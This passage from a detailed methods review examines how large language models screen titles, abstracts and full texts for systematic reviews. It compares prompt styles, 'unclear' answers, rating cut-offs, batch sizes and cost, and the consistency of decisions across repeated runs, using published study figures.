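Neither model excluded any of the 15 records used in the two meta-analyses. When the researchers reread GPT-4's 18 misses, they judged 13 of the exclusions justified. They reread only the misses, so this check could raise GPT-4's sensitivity but not lower it.

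The layers made some errors easy to trace. The criteria for the drug review called for randomised trials "at the individual or cluster level", a phrase meant to allow both kinds. GPT-3.5 rejected two randomised trials because they didn't specify the level. Both models also rejected a trial because its patients had alcohol dependence as well as bipolar disorder, although the criteria didn't rule this out. Matsui and colleagues didn't run a single combined prompt on the same records, so their results don't show whether the layers improved accuracy.

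### Examples and reasoning

Some prompts include example records with the correct decisions, and others tell the model to reason step by step before answering. Han, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Evaluating Prompting Strategies and Large Language Models in Systematic Literature Review Screening*, compared these methods using six models and 1,376 records about automating reviews, of which 491 were relevant. They also tried "self-reflection", in which the model criticises its first answer and revises it. The table shows averages across the six models. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

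| Prompt | Sensitivity | Precision | Relevant records missed | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 97.1% | 83.4% | 14 | 100 |
| Reasoning | 96.4% | 85.5% | 18 | 83 |
| Examples | 95.4% | 87.5% | 23 | 68 |
| Examples and reasoning | 93.0% | 90.1% | 34 | 52 |
| Self-reflection | 94.6% | 75.3% | 27 | 163 |

Compared with plain instructions, combining examples and reasoning in the prompt halved the number of irrelevant records kept but more than doubled the misses. The combination had the highest accuracy and F1, but plain instructions were safer for abstract screening. In a typical medical search with 2,928 records, 29 of them relevant, the combination would miss about two relevant studies instead of one and leave about 157 fewer irrelevant articles to read in full at the same error rates. Self-reflection missed more relevant records and kept more irrelevant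 ones than plain instructions did.

Prompt type had little effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but a large effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o had its highest F1 with instructions only, Gemini 2.5 Flash with examples, and Llama 4 Maverick with examples and reasoning. *SciLitBench* likewise found no average gain from including two or five examples in abstract screening, although several strong models did best with examples. On full texts, the models it tested gained more from examples that included a person's reasons and supporting quotations.

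### Letting the model answer "unclear"

A third answer, besides yes and no, lets the model flag records that don't contain enough information for a decision. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a 2026 review of treatments for brittle bone disease, GPT-4o could answer yes, maybe or no, and the team kept every "maybe". The model found all 13 studies that people included in the end, but it also kept 96 irrelevant records. With only 13 studies, its true sensitivity could be as low as 75%. *Accelerating Disease Model Parameter Extraction*, which tested GPT-4o on research about animal-borne diseases, used "Unsure" and four other answers, from "Definitely Include" to "Definitely Exclude".

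Letting a model label a paper as unsure doesn't always help, since it can misjudge its own uncertainty as well as the record. In Behrouzian and colleagues' Cochrane test, cited by Huotala and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.1 both did better when they had to exclude a paper immediately than when they could label it as unsure.

Teams can also identify some unclear records without the model. Homiar and colleagues found that abstracts under 20 words gave GPT-4o too little information, and they recommend setting a minimum length or sending such records to a person.

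### Ratings and cut-offs

*Methodological insights into ChatGPT's screening performance in systematic reviews* (Issaiy, Ghanaati and colleagues, 2024) reports a May 2023 test of a rating scale with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model rated the relevance of 1,198 abstracts on six radiology topics, using a scale from 1 (least relevant) to 5. Two experts had screened the same abstracts and judged 148 relevant, with a third settling their disagreements. The table is calculated from the published counts.

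| Rating | Relevant records with this rating | Irrelevant records with this rating | Missed if this is the lowest rating kept | Left to read if this is the lowest rating kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 564 | 0 | 1,198 |
| 2 | 1 | 120 | 7 | 627 |
| 3 | 33 | 228 | 8 | 506 |
| 4 | 92 | 125 | 41 | 245 |
| 5 | 15 | 13 | 133 | 28 |

Suppose the model gives a 3 to an abstract that describes ultrasound scans of patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg but doesn't report how accurate the scans were. Someone will read the full article to find out if the cut-off is 3, but not if it is 4. In this test, raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 would spare people 261 records but lose the 33 relevant ones among them, about one in eight.

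Lowering the cut-off enough to recover every miss would eliminate the savings, because seven relevant records scored 1 and keeping them would mean keeping all 1,198. Issaiy and colleagues chose a cut-off of 3 because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They calculated that sum on the same 1,198 records, so the sensitivity of 95% is probably somewhat too high.

Changing the rating scale can also affect the result. Huotala and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dennstädt and colleagues in which switching from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale significantly changed performance. A team can't assume that a cut-off of 3 on the shorter scale corresponds to 6 on the longer one.

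Some tools, such as the plugin by Kataoka and colleagues, prompt the model for the probability that a record is relevant. If the probabilities were well calibrated, about 20% of the records rated 0.2 would be relevant, and a team could estimate how many relevant studies each cut-off would miss. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested a screening tool on two reviews and found poor calibration on the first, even for models with high accuracy. Poorly calibrated scores can still put records in a useful order, but people have to screen a sample themselves to find a safe cut-off.

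### Why a tuned prompt looks better than it is

If a team tries several prompts on the same records and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. Suppose each of 20 prompts has a true sensitivity of 90%, and the test set contains 30 relevant records. The chance that a given prompt finds all 30 is:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

If the prompts' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 20 finds them all would be:

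1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁰ ≈ 0.58

The team would then have more than a 50% chance of finding a prompt that looks perfect in testing but misses one study in ten on new records. Real prompts for the same model miss many of the same records, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still inflates the best score.

Rewording a prompt to fix particular mistakes adds to the problem. If a model misses a trial of imipramine, an antidepressant, the team can add the drug's name to the prompt. The model will probably keep that record next time, but it may still miss a trial of a drug that nobody named. Homiar and colleagues named two drugs in their prompt, but they measured accuracy on records they hadn't used to write it. Joos and colleagues wrote their alternative prompts after reading the model's reasons for its misses, then tested them on the same 88 relevant records. Their results are a better guide to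 the direction of each change than to how many studies the prompts would miss in another review.

Figalová and colleagues avoided this kind of tuning in their review of the social meaning of gaze. They used 28 records to check that the models processed every record and answered in the right format, but didn't choose between prompts by how well the answers matched human decisions. But one of the models they tested, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, helped write the prompt, which may have given it an advantage.

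Borderline records are useful for improving a prompt, and *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* recommends testing on them because most other records are easy. But results on them are a poor measure of overall accuracy. In a 2026 study that Huotala and colleagues cite, Józwiak and colleagues chose the 100 papers on which models disagreed most, and optimising the prompt raised sensitivity by 3.7% to 37.1%, depending on the model. The gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary search, where models already agree on most records.

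### Using a prompt with another review or model

A prompt that works well on new records from one review may fail on another. Much of what Homiar and colleagues added, such as the drug names, is useful only for their topic. Even within a review that a team keeps updating, new research can start to use different terms from those in the prompt. The 515-prompt study offers some support for general rules, since it estimated average effects over four medical reviews, but it tested only three open-weight models from 2024.

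A prompt change that raises one model's sensitivity can lower another's. In the second review (7,741 abstracts, 71 included studies) tested in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, a modified prompt raised Gemini Flash's sensitivity from 21% to 55% but lowered gpt-5-nano's from 44% to 37%. The modified prompt still improved gpt-5-nano's ranking of the records. The chance that it scored a random relevant record above a random irrelevant one rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Its yes-or-no decisions had become stricter, so a lower cut-off might have turned the better ranking into higher sensitivity.

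Research on other kinds of text classification has found similar results. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills by topic and detect emotion in survey answers. Adding a little context to the prompt produced most of the gain in accuracy, and adding more sometimes reduced it. One useful addition corrected the models' tendency to file abortion bills under health, when the researchers' codebook puts them under civil rights. The effects differed between models and tasks, so Gunes and colleagues recommend testing each new use separately.

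## What happens when many records share one request?

A single request can carry one record or several hundred. On average, strong models have screened about as accurately with 100 records per request as with one, but batching can change the decisions on many individual records. In very large batches, some models miss half the relevant records without any visible error.

### What batching saves

Teams batch records mainly to avoid sending the same instructions thousands of times. Suppose the instructions and criteria take up 1,200 tokens and an average title and abstract takes up 300. With b records in each request, the number of tokens the model reads per record is:

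1,200 / b + 300

Each record takes 1,500 input tokens when sent alone, 360 in a batch of 20 and 312 in a batch of 100. The table applies these figures to a typical medical search of 2,928 records, at the GPT-5.2 price of $1.75 per million input tokens given in OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*.

| Records per request | Requests | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,928 | 4.39 million | $7.69 |
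| 1, with cached instructions | 2,928 | 4.39 million | $2.15 |
| 20 | 147 | 1.05 million | $1.85 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.91 million | $1.60 |

Batches of 20 bring most of the saving. Caching saves nearly as much with each record in its own request. When many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the processed text and charge less for reusing it, 90% less for GPT-5.2 and 50% less for GPT-4o. The instructions therefore have to come before the record. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI also requires the shared text to be at least 1,024 tokens long.

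The table leaves out the replies, which can cost more than the input if the model reasons before it answers. Even so, batching saves little money on one review. It matters more to people who work in a chat interface, because they can paste in 30 groups of records but not 2,928 single ones.

Providers also use "batch" for a different service, a queue for requests that aren't urgent. With OpenAI's *Batch API*, a team uploads a file of up to 50,000 requests and gets the results within 24 hours at half the usual price. Each line of the file is a separate request, so if a team puts one record on each line, the model processes each record separately. Anthropic's *Batch processing* offers the same discount and also handles each request independently. In a methods section, "batch processing" could mean either practice, but one record can affect the decision on another only when they share a request.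 A smaller risk with the queue is that results may come back in a different order, so a program has to match them to records by ID.

### From 1 to 790 records at a time

Fagerberg and colleagues tested the effect of batch size by sending the stem cell review's 790 records, 93 of them relevant, to four models in batches of 1, 10, 25, 50, 100, 150, 200, 400 and 790. They ran each combination of model and batch size ten times in July and August 2025, for 7,900 decisions per combination. The prompt asked for a numbered table with a decision and a one-sentence reason for each record. If the table had the wrong number of rows, a program repeated the request up to three times before recording a failure.

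| Model | Sensitivity at 100 | Specificity at 100 | Largest batch completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.95 | 790 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.99 | 0.96 | 400 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.93 | 400 |

All four models returned usable tables for batches of up to 200 records. GPT-5 failed at 400, even after retries. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro handled all 790 records at once, with a sensitivity of 0.98.

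The models' advertised limits don't predict these failures. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both accept up to 400,000 input tokens and can write up to 128,000. At 300 tokens each, 400 records come to only 120,000 tokens. GPT-5 mini completed the 400-record batch, but GPT-5 didn't.

With 400 records per request, GPT-5 mini completed all ten runs with only one retry, but its sensitivity fell from 0.88 at 200 records to 0.48. It missed about 48 of the 93 relevant records, compared with 11 at 200. A team that checked only whether every record had an answer would have missed this drop. Fagerberg and colleagues put the model's effective limit at about 150 records.

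Two models were also less sensitive when they screened one record at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sensitivity of 0.85 at batch size 1, compared with 0.95 at 100 and 0.98 at 200. GPT-5 had 0.95 at batch size 1 and between 0.97 and 0.99 at the larger sizes it could handle. Variation between runs doesn't explain the result for Flash, because its 95% interval over ten runs was only 0.85 to 0.86. The corrected labels don't explain it either, because the team had rechecked labels that contradicted the decisions at batch size 1, which should have favoured that size.

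One possible cause is a rule in the prompt to include any record from the same study as one already included. The 93 relevant records came from 53 trials, so the rule could have helped with about 40 of the records. With one record per request, the model had no earlier record to compare. Larger batches are more likely to contain another report of the same trial, which fits the gradual improvement in Flash. Repeating the test without the rule would show whether this is the cause.

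These results come from one review of randomised trials on one treatment. Of its 697 irrelevant records, 651 were easy to exclude, such as a study of head and neck cancer. The team shuffled the records once and kept that order for every batch size and all ten runs. At a batch size of 400, each run consisted of only two requests. Another order could give different results. The team also left failed runs out of the accuracy figures, which may make models near their limits look more accurate than they are.

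### Similar scores, different decisions

A model's average sensitivity can stay the same even if it misses different records. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, compared the decisions record by record. Between March and May 2026, they tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini on 6,642 records from five reviews in the software engineering benchmark SESR-Eval. Each model screened every record alone and in a batch of 20, with and without a sentence stating the review's true prevalence.

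The decision flip rate is the share of records whose decision differs between two conditions. When Llama screened records in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, its flip rate ranged from 5.6% to 26.7% across reviews. GPT-5 mini's ranged from 1.3% to 14.0%. Llama's median change in F2 was only −0.034, but F2 rose or fell by up to 0.10 in individual reviews. The table shows how batching changed the share of records each model kept.

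| Review topic | Prevalence | Llama: change in share kept | GPT-5 mini: change in share kept | Llama: change in F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points | −0.092 |
| Code comments | 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points | +0.096 |
| Code smells (signs of poor design) | 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points | −0.034 |
| Certifying machine learning systems | 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points | +0.043 |
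| Conflicts when merging software models | 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points | −0.101 |

In the review of code comments, Llama's F2 rose from 0.37 to 0.46, but most of the changed decisions were wrong. Llama switched 101 records from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of them were relevant. The published counts imply that it also switched 13 records the other way, all of them relevant. In total, the decision changed for 42 of the review's 71 relevant records, either because of how the team sent them or by chance.

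The direction of the change varied with prevalence. When screening in batches, Llama kept more records in the four reviews where fewer than 20% were relevant, and far fewer in the balanced review, where it changed 80 of 300 decisions, 78 of them from "include" to "exclude". Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards keeping a moderate share of each batch. At a prevalence of 2.9%, about 55% of random batches of 20 contain no relevant records, so a model that tends to keep something from every batch would include irrelevant records.

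Random flips could also produce some of this pattern, because if a model excludes most records, most flips will turn exclusions into inclusions. But random flips alone are unlikely to produce a split of 78 to 2. The evidence for stricter decisions at high prevalence still comes from only one review.

The results for GPT-5 mini are less certain because Hida and colleagues ran each condition only once. They report a temperature of zero for both models, but Pipal, Vogel and colleagues found in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. Some of its flips are therefore probably ordinary variation between runs. Adding only the sentence about prevalence to the batched requests flipped 0.9% to 9.3% of its decisions, not much less than batching did.

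That sentence didn't make either model clearly better. With single records, it changed at most 2.3% of Llama's decisions and 6.3% of GPT-5 mini's. With batches, it changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions. Hida and colleagues think the sentence may have had little effect in a longer prompt. But identical decisions over more than 330 pairs of requests are surprising, and could also mean that the sentence never reached the model or that the program reused saved answers. A team wouldn't know the true prevalence before screening and could only give the model an estimate.

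### Tests on tweets and bill titles

Researchers who classify short texts have tried more models and larger batches. Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of 1 to 1,000. The models answered four questions about each tweet, including whether it was relevant and what position it took. With 100 tweets per batch, six of the eight models were within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets, and the cost was more than 80% lower.

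Larger batches affected some models far more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, and the Google and Alibaba models lost three or four points by 1,000 records per request. At 250 records and above, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points and returned many answers that the program couldn't read.

The team also put several questions in one request. For 100,000 tweets and four questions, sending 25 tweets with all four questions in each request would cut the number of requests from 400,000 to 4,000 and the estimated cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50. The relative savings are larger than for abstracts because a tweet is short compared with the instructions.

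A two-point loss in accuracy could be much more serious in screening, where relevant records are far rarer than in the tweet test, in which 59% of tweets were relevant. The yes-or-no question about relevance, the closest to screening, was also among the most affected by batching, with most models losing five to nine points on it by a batch size of 1,000.

Gunes and colleagues also tested batches of 1, 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 titles per request on the titles of congressional bills. In more than half of the prompt configurations, a larger batch was more accurate than single titles, and they concluded that batching is often the better choice. But if batch size made no difference, one of the four larger sizes would come first in 80% of configurations. The finding suggests that batching does little harm here, and is weak evidence that it helps. Accuracy fell noticeably at 1,000 titles, especially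 with GPT-4o.

### Why the other records might matter

The number of items seems to matter more than the length of the text. GPT-5 mini's performance broke down at 250 tweets and at somewhere between 200 and 400 abstracts, although abstracts are much longer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested this more directly in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave sixteen models sets of up to 2,000 items and asked for totals, such as the number of positive film reviews. The models had classified every item correctly when given it alone. Their performance was slightly worse with about 20 to 100 items and much worse with larger sets. Adding irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the length of each item made little difference.

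These tests exaggerate how often a model gets a single item wrong, because one mistake can make a total wrong. If a model classified each of 100 items correctly 99% of the time, it would get all 100 right only about 37% of the time. The tests still suggest that making many judgments is a bigger problem for models than reading a lot of text. Similarly, Pipal and colleagues found that asking 25 questions about each tweet lowered accuracy, but padding a four-question prompt to the same length didn't.

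More judgments also require a longer reply, and none of these experiments separated the effects of the two. A model may also use less reasoning on each record when it has to judge many. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 sets of questions. When a request contained 15 questions instead of one, the models' reasoning fell from about 2,950 tokens per question to 710, but their average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

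When given one question at a time, the models sometimes kept rechecking a correct answer until they ran out of tokens. Too much reasoning could also lead a model to reject a relevant record for a spurious reason. This might help explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when given one abstract at a time, but nobody has tested that explanation on screening.

Experiments suggest that models compare items with each other, though the experiments used older models and a different task. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models rate, from 0 to 3, how well passages answered a web search query. Each request began with either highly relevant or irrelevant passages, followed by the same moderately relevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the moderately relevant passages lower scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones,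 whatever the batch length. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches, and the effect reversed in the longest. If this happens in screening, a model could exclude a borderline abstract because it follows several clearly eligible ones.

Attempts to remove the effect by changing the prompt have had mixed results. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models to imitate people with particular personality traits. Some traits reduced the effect, but the best one depended on the model. The researchers didn't test whether the ratings became more accurate.

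A record's position in the batch could matter too. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested whether fifteen models could tell which of two labels was more common in a set of items. In the main test, the sets had 2,000 items, 55% of them with one label. Changing only the order of the items could change a model's accuracy by 40 to 90 percentage points or more. Models usually did best when the items with the more common label came first, and the effect was visible even with 100 items. In 72% of 222 reasoning traces behind wrong answers, the model mainly mentioned items from the beginning of the set and typically stopped within the first 200.

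In that experiment, a model could skip most items and still answer. In screening, it has to write a decision for each record, so the position effect may be smaller. Order mattered most when items with the same label were next to each other. In the same team's earlier test with totals, random reshuffling had changed little. Fagerberg, Hida and their colleagues shuffled their records, so their results may not apply to a list sorted by date or relevance, where similar records can end up together.

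### How many records to send

For a medical review with clear criteria, the evidence supports up to about 100 records per request with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash is riskier at that size because it missed about one relevant record in 20. Larger batches save almost nothing more, and GPT-5 mini missed 12% of relevant records at 200 per request.

That limit comes from a single review, and it holds less well for reviews whose criteria need more interpretation. In the software engineering reviews, batches of only 20 records changed many of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions. In the gaze review by Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the eligible records when it received the records in files of about 100, but only 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these screening tests, so the safe batch size for later models is unknown.

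A team that wants to batch records with an untested model has little reason to put more than 20 in a request. If people won't read the records the model excludes, sending every record separately is the more cautious default, since no record can then affect the decision on another. With cached instructions, this would add about 30 cents to the input cost in the example above. Separate requests aren't always more accurate, as the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash shows, so the team should measure sensitivity at the batch size it plans to use. If it batches, it should shuffle the records first.

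## Does the model decide the same way when the query is rerun?

The model decides the same way for most records. In most published repeat tests on titles and abstracts, two runs of the same model agreed on more than 90% of records. But the decisions that change can involve eligible studies, and these changes may barely affect the model's overall sensitivity.

Two runs of a model can have the same sensitivity but keep different records, so a team has to compare the runs record by record to see which decisions changed. For example, if a model keeps 90 of 100 relevant records in each run, its sensitivity is 90% both times, whether it missed the same ten records twice or a different ten in the second run. More generally, if it keeps b records only in the first run and c only in the second, b + c decisions have changed, but the totals differ by b − c because changes in opposite directions cancel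 out.

### Two runs of GPT-5.4 on the same records

Figalová and colleagues made this comparison in their review of the social meaning of gaze. A study qualified if it examined gaze, or a related eye behaviour, as something that carries meaning between people. Applying this criterion takes judgment, because many studies track eye movements without considering their social meaning, and others study eye contact as communication without describing it that way. Screeners could answer "unclear", and the team kept those records.

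The review lead screened all 1,131 records in about 20 hours. Four trained psychology students split the same records and took 27 hours in total. In March 2026, the team also made seven runs with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through the ordinary web interfaces. One run was a deliberate repeat, in which GPT-5.4 rescreened on 18 March the records it had screened the day before, with the same prompt, record order and files of about 100 records. The repeat took 52 minutes of screening time. The table gives sensitivity for the 316 records that the team confirmed as eligible.

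| Screener | Records kept | Eligible records found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 477 | 262 | 82.9% |
| Four students | 509 | 260 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100, first run | 493 | 261 | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100, second run | 509 | 262 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of 10 | 503 | 252 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 391 | 211 | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 714 | 244 | 77.2% |
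| Gemini 3, all at once | 667 | 209 | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 | 641 | 265 | 83.9% |

The two matching GPT-5.4 runs found 261 and 262 eligible records, so their sensitivities are almost equal. Their decisions on individual records differ more:

| | Kept in second run | Rejected in second run |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept in first run** | 454 | 39 |
| **Rejected in first run** | 55 | 583 |

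The runs disagreed on 94 records. The first run kept 43.6% of all records and the second kept 45.0%, so the usual formula for kappa gives:

Po = (454 + 583) / 1,131 = 0.917

Pe = 0.436 × 0.450 + 0.564 × 0.550 = 0.506

kappa = (0.917 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.83

Of the 94 records, 29 were eligible studies, 14 of them kept only by the first run and 15 only by the second. A team that had used the second run instead of the first would have swapped 14 eligible studies for 15 others, with almost no change in sensitivity. Runs can differ this much even when kappa is above 0.8, a level often called "almost perfect" agreement.

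This was a single repeat, so another might agree more or less. The provider could also have made an unannounced change to the model or its interface overnight. Still, repeating the query changed far fewer decisions than changing how the records were sent. Between sending the records in files of about 100 and sending them all at once, GPT-5.4's decisions differed on 17.5% of records and Gemini 3's on 37.6%.

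### Twelve models at temperature zero

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) tested more models with more repeats than the batching experiment on SESR-Eval. Twelve models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each screened the records of two finished reviews five times at temperature zero. One review, on artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, had 126 records, and the other, on types of users in educational games, had 392. The tests ran from May to October 2025, and the newest models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

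The models rated their agreement with each of two inclusion criteria from 1 to 7. A program kept a record if both ratings were at least 5. Agreement between the five runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. It also varied by criterion and review.

These values measure the stability of the ratings, not of the final decisions. The researchers used AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between two ratings. On a seven-point scale, the penalty is the squared difference divided by 36:

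| Ratings in two runs | Penalty | Does the criterion's result change? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1/36 (3%) | No |
| 4 and 5 | 1/36 (3%) | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 9/36 (25%) | No |

A model could therefore have a low AC2 and still make the same decisions on every run, or have a high AC2 and change its decision on many borderline records. An AC2 of 0.55 doesn't mean the model reversed 45% of its decisions.

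Accuracy is closer to what a review team needs, although as a total it can hide changes in individual decisions. On the smaller review, GPT-4o's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over the five runs, or three to four records. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.2 points, despite its low AC2. Models were on average 5.6 points less accurate when given only titles and keywords than when given abstracts, and the best and worst models were 22 points apart on the smaller review. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the run, but setting the temperature to zero didn't guarantee the same answers.

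### Full texts in the joint-infection study

The largest change between two runs comes from a test on full texts. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran the screening for a published review of antibiotics given into the bone or a vein during joint replacement. GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each screened 165 titles and abstracts and 26 full texts on 12 October 2025, and again on 1 November in new sessions. The original reviewers had included 15 of the 26 full texts.

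| Model | Articles kept, first and second trial | Eligible articles missed, first and second trial | Kappa with the reviewers, first and second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17, 17 | 0, 1 | 0.839, 0.677 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 11, 16 | 6, 0 | 0.399, 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17, 17 | 0, 0 | 0.839, 0.839 |

GPT-5 Pro rejected six eligible articles in the first trial and kept all six in the second. The two kappas compare each trial with the reviewers, so neither measures how well the trials agree with each other. Given the published counts, the model must also have changed its decision on either one or three ineligible articles, so the trials disagreed on seven or nine of the 26. Their kappa with each other was therefore 0.48 or 0.33.

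With only 26 articles, a few decisions have a large effect on kappa. All six eligible articles also changed in the same direction. That would happen about 3% of the time if each were equally likely to change either way, so the shift between sessions may not be due to chance. Shin and colleagues can't rule out that the companies updated their models in the three weeks between trials.

GPT-5 kept 17 articles in each run. In the second run, it rejected an eligible randomised trial that it had kept in the first, and kept one more ineligible article. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same decision on all 26 articles both times.

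On the abstracts, by contrast, GPT-5 Pro was the most consistent of the three models. It made the same decision both times on 156 of 165 records (94.5%), compared with 154 (93.3%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 124 (75.2%) for GPT-5. In the second trial, GPT-5 rejected 32 records that it had kept three weeks earlier and kept nine that it had rejected. Of the 26 records that people had sent to full-text review, it kept 25 in the first trial and 22 in the second. A model's consistency on abstracts therefore predicted its consistency on full texts poorly.

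### Tests with steadier results

In the review of drugs that act on dopamine, Homiar and colleagues found almost no changes in the model's decisions between runs. They used GPT-4o through an API at temperature zero, with the true-or-false prompt described earlier. They ran 50 randomly chosen records ten times each, and no decision to include or exclude changed. They then ran 73 records of studies included in the review ten times each, and the model wrongly excluded a record once in 730 runs.

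The reasons for exclusion were less stable than the decisions. The model sometimes marked a study as not being about depression and sometimes didn't, but excluded it either way. An irrelevant record usually fails several criteria, so one answer can change without affecting the outcome. Unstable reasons matter little for abstracts but would matter more for full texts, where reviewers have to give reasons for some exclusions.

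Neither sample contained many difficult records. Of the records with abstracts in the main test set, people had kept only 2.7%, so a random sample of 50 would contain about one that people had kept. Finding no changes in 50 records is compatible with decisions changing on up to 6% of all records, by the rule of three. The 73 included studies had all passed full-text reading, so most were probably clear cases. About ten of them probably came from the records used to write the prompt, because the test sets contained only 63 included studies. The team didn't rerun the 25 records that people had considered worth reading in full but GPT-4o had rejected, which would have been a harder test.

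Tests on complete sets of records give a better idea of the usual rate. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* (Zhan, Suvada and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs of Review Copilot, a GPT-4 tool, on four medical reviews with about 6,200 records. The runs agreed on an average of 95.4% of titles and abstracts (kappa 0.83) and 89.8% of full texts (kappa 0.74). The kappa for abstracts matches that of the gaze review despite the higher percentage agreement, because Review Copilot kept a smaller share of records, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

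*Reproducibility of AI Recommendations During Title-Abstract Screening*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Sharma, Kamboj and colleagues, tested GPT-5 mini on 1,523 records in the commercial tool EasySLR. Two of the four authors work for the company behind the tool. The model screened the records five times in succession and another five times at four-hour intervals. All five decisions matched for 90.2% of records in the first series and 90.9% in the second, so waiting between runs made little difference.

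Agreement across five runs is a stricter test than agreement across two, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the others. If five yes-or-no decisions split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree. If they split three to two, four of the ten agree. For the first series, average agreement between two runs was therefore:

90.2% + (0.6 × 5.1%) + (0.4 × 4.7%) ≈ 95.1%

The second series gives 95.6%. According to the abstract, three of the five runs also gave identical decisions for every record. If the three matching runs could differ from record to record, this is true of any five yes-or-no answers and gives no information about the model.

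*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) tested a model given extra training for one review. The model gave each of the 8,277 records the same label in all three runs, even though each run used a different temperature (0.1, 0.4 and 0.8). The table compares the tests on titles and abstracts. For GPT-5 mini, the last column gives the average for all pairs of runs.

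| Test | Model | Records | Runs | Same decision in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | GPT-5 | 165 | 2 | 75.2% |
| Figalová and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1,131 | 2 | 91.7% |
| Shin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 165 | 2 | 93.3% |
| Shin and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro | 165 | 2 | 94.5% |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 1,523 | 5, twice | 95.1% and 95.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 6,200 | 2 | 95.4% |
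| Homiar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 | 10 | 100% |
| *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* | Fine-tuned model | 8,277 | 3 | 100% |

### Why some tests find more changes than others

Clear criteria probably explain part of the gap between the dopamine and gaze reviews. An abstract usually shows whether a study tested a drug on people with depression, but judging whether a study treats gaze as meaningful takes interpretation, and small differences in how the model weighs the text can change the answer. In software engineering reviews, Huotala and colleagues found that different models also agree less on criteria that need interpretation. But clear criteria don't guarantee consistent decisions. GPT-5 changed its decision on a quarter of the abstracts in the joint-infection review, which had a narrow question about how surgeons give an antibiotic.

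Rerunning the query also changes more decisions when more of the records are borderline. If a model has a probability p of keeping a record on each run, two independent runs disagree on that record with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a record that the model keeps half the time, but only 2% for one that it keeps 99% of the time.

The five-run test of GPT-5 mini suggests that the model's decisions varied on a small group of records and were consistent on most of the others. All five decisions matched for 90.2% of records, which could be explained by every record having the same 2% chance of an unusual answer on each run. But only about 0.4% of records would then split three to two, and the actual share was 4.7%.

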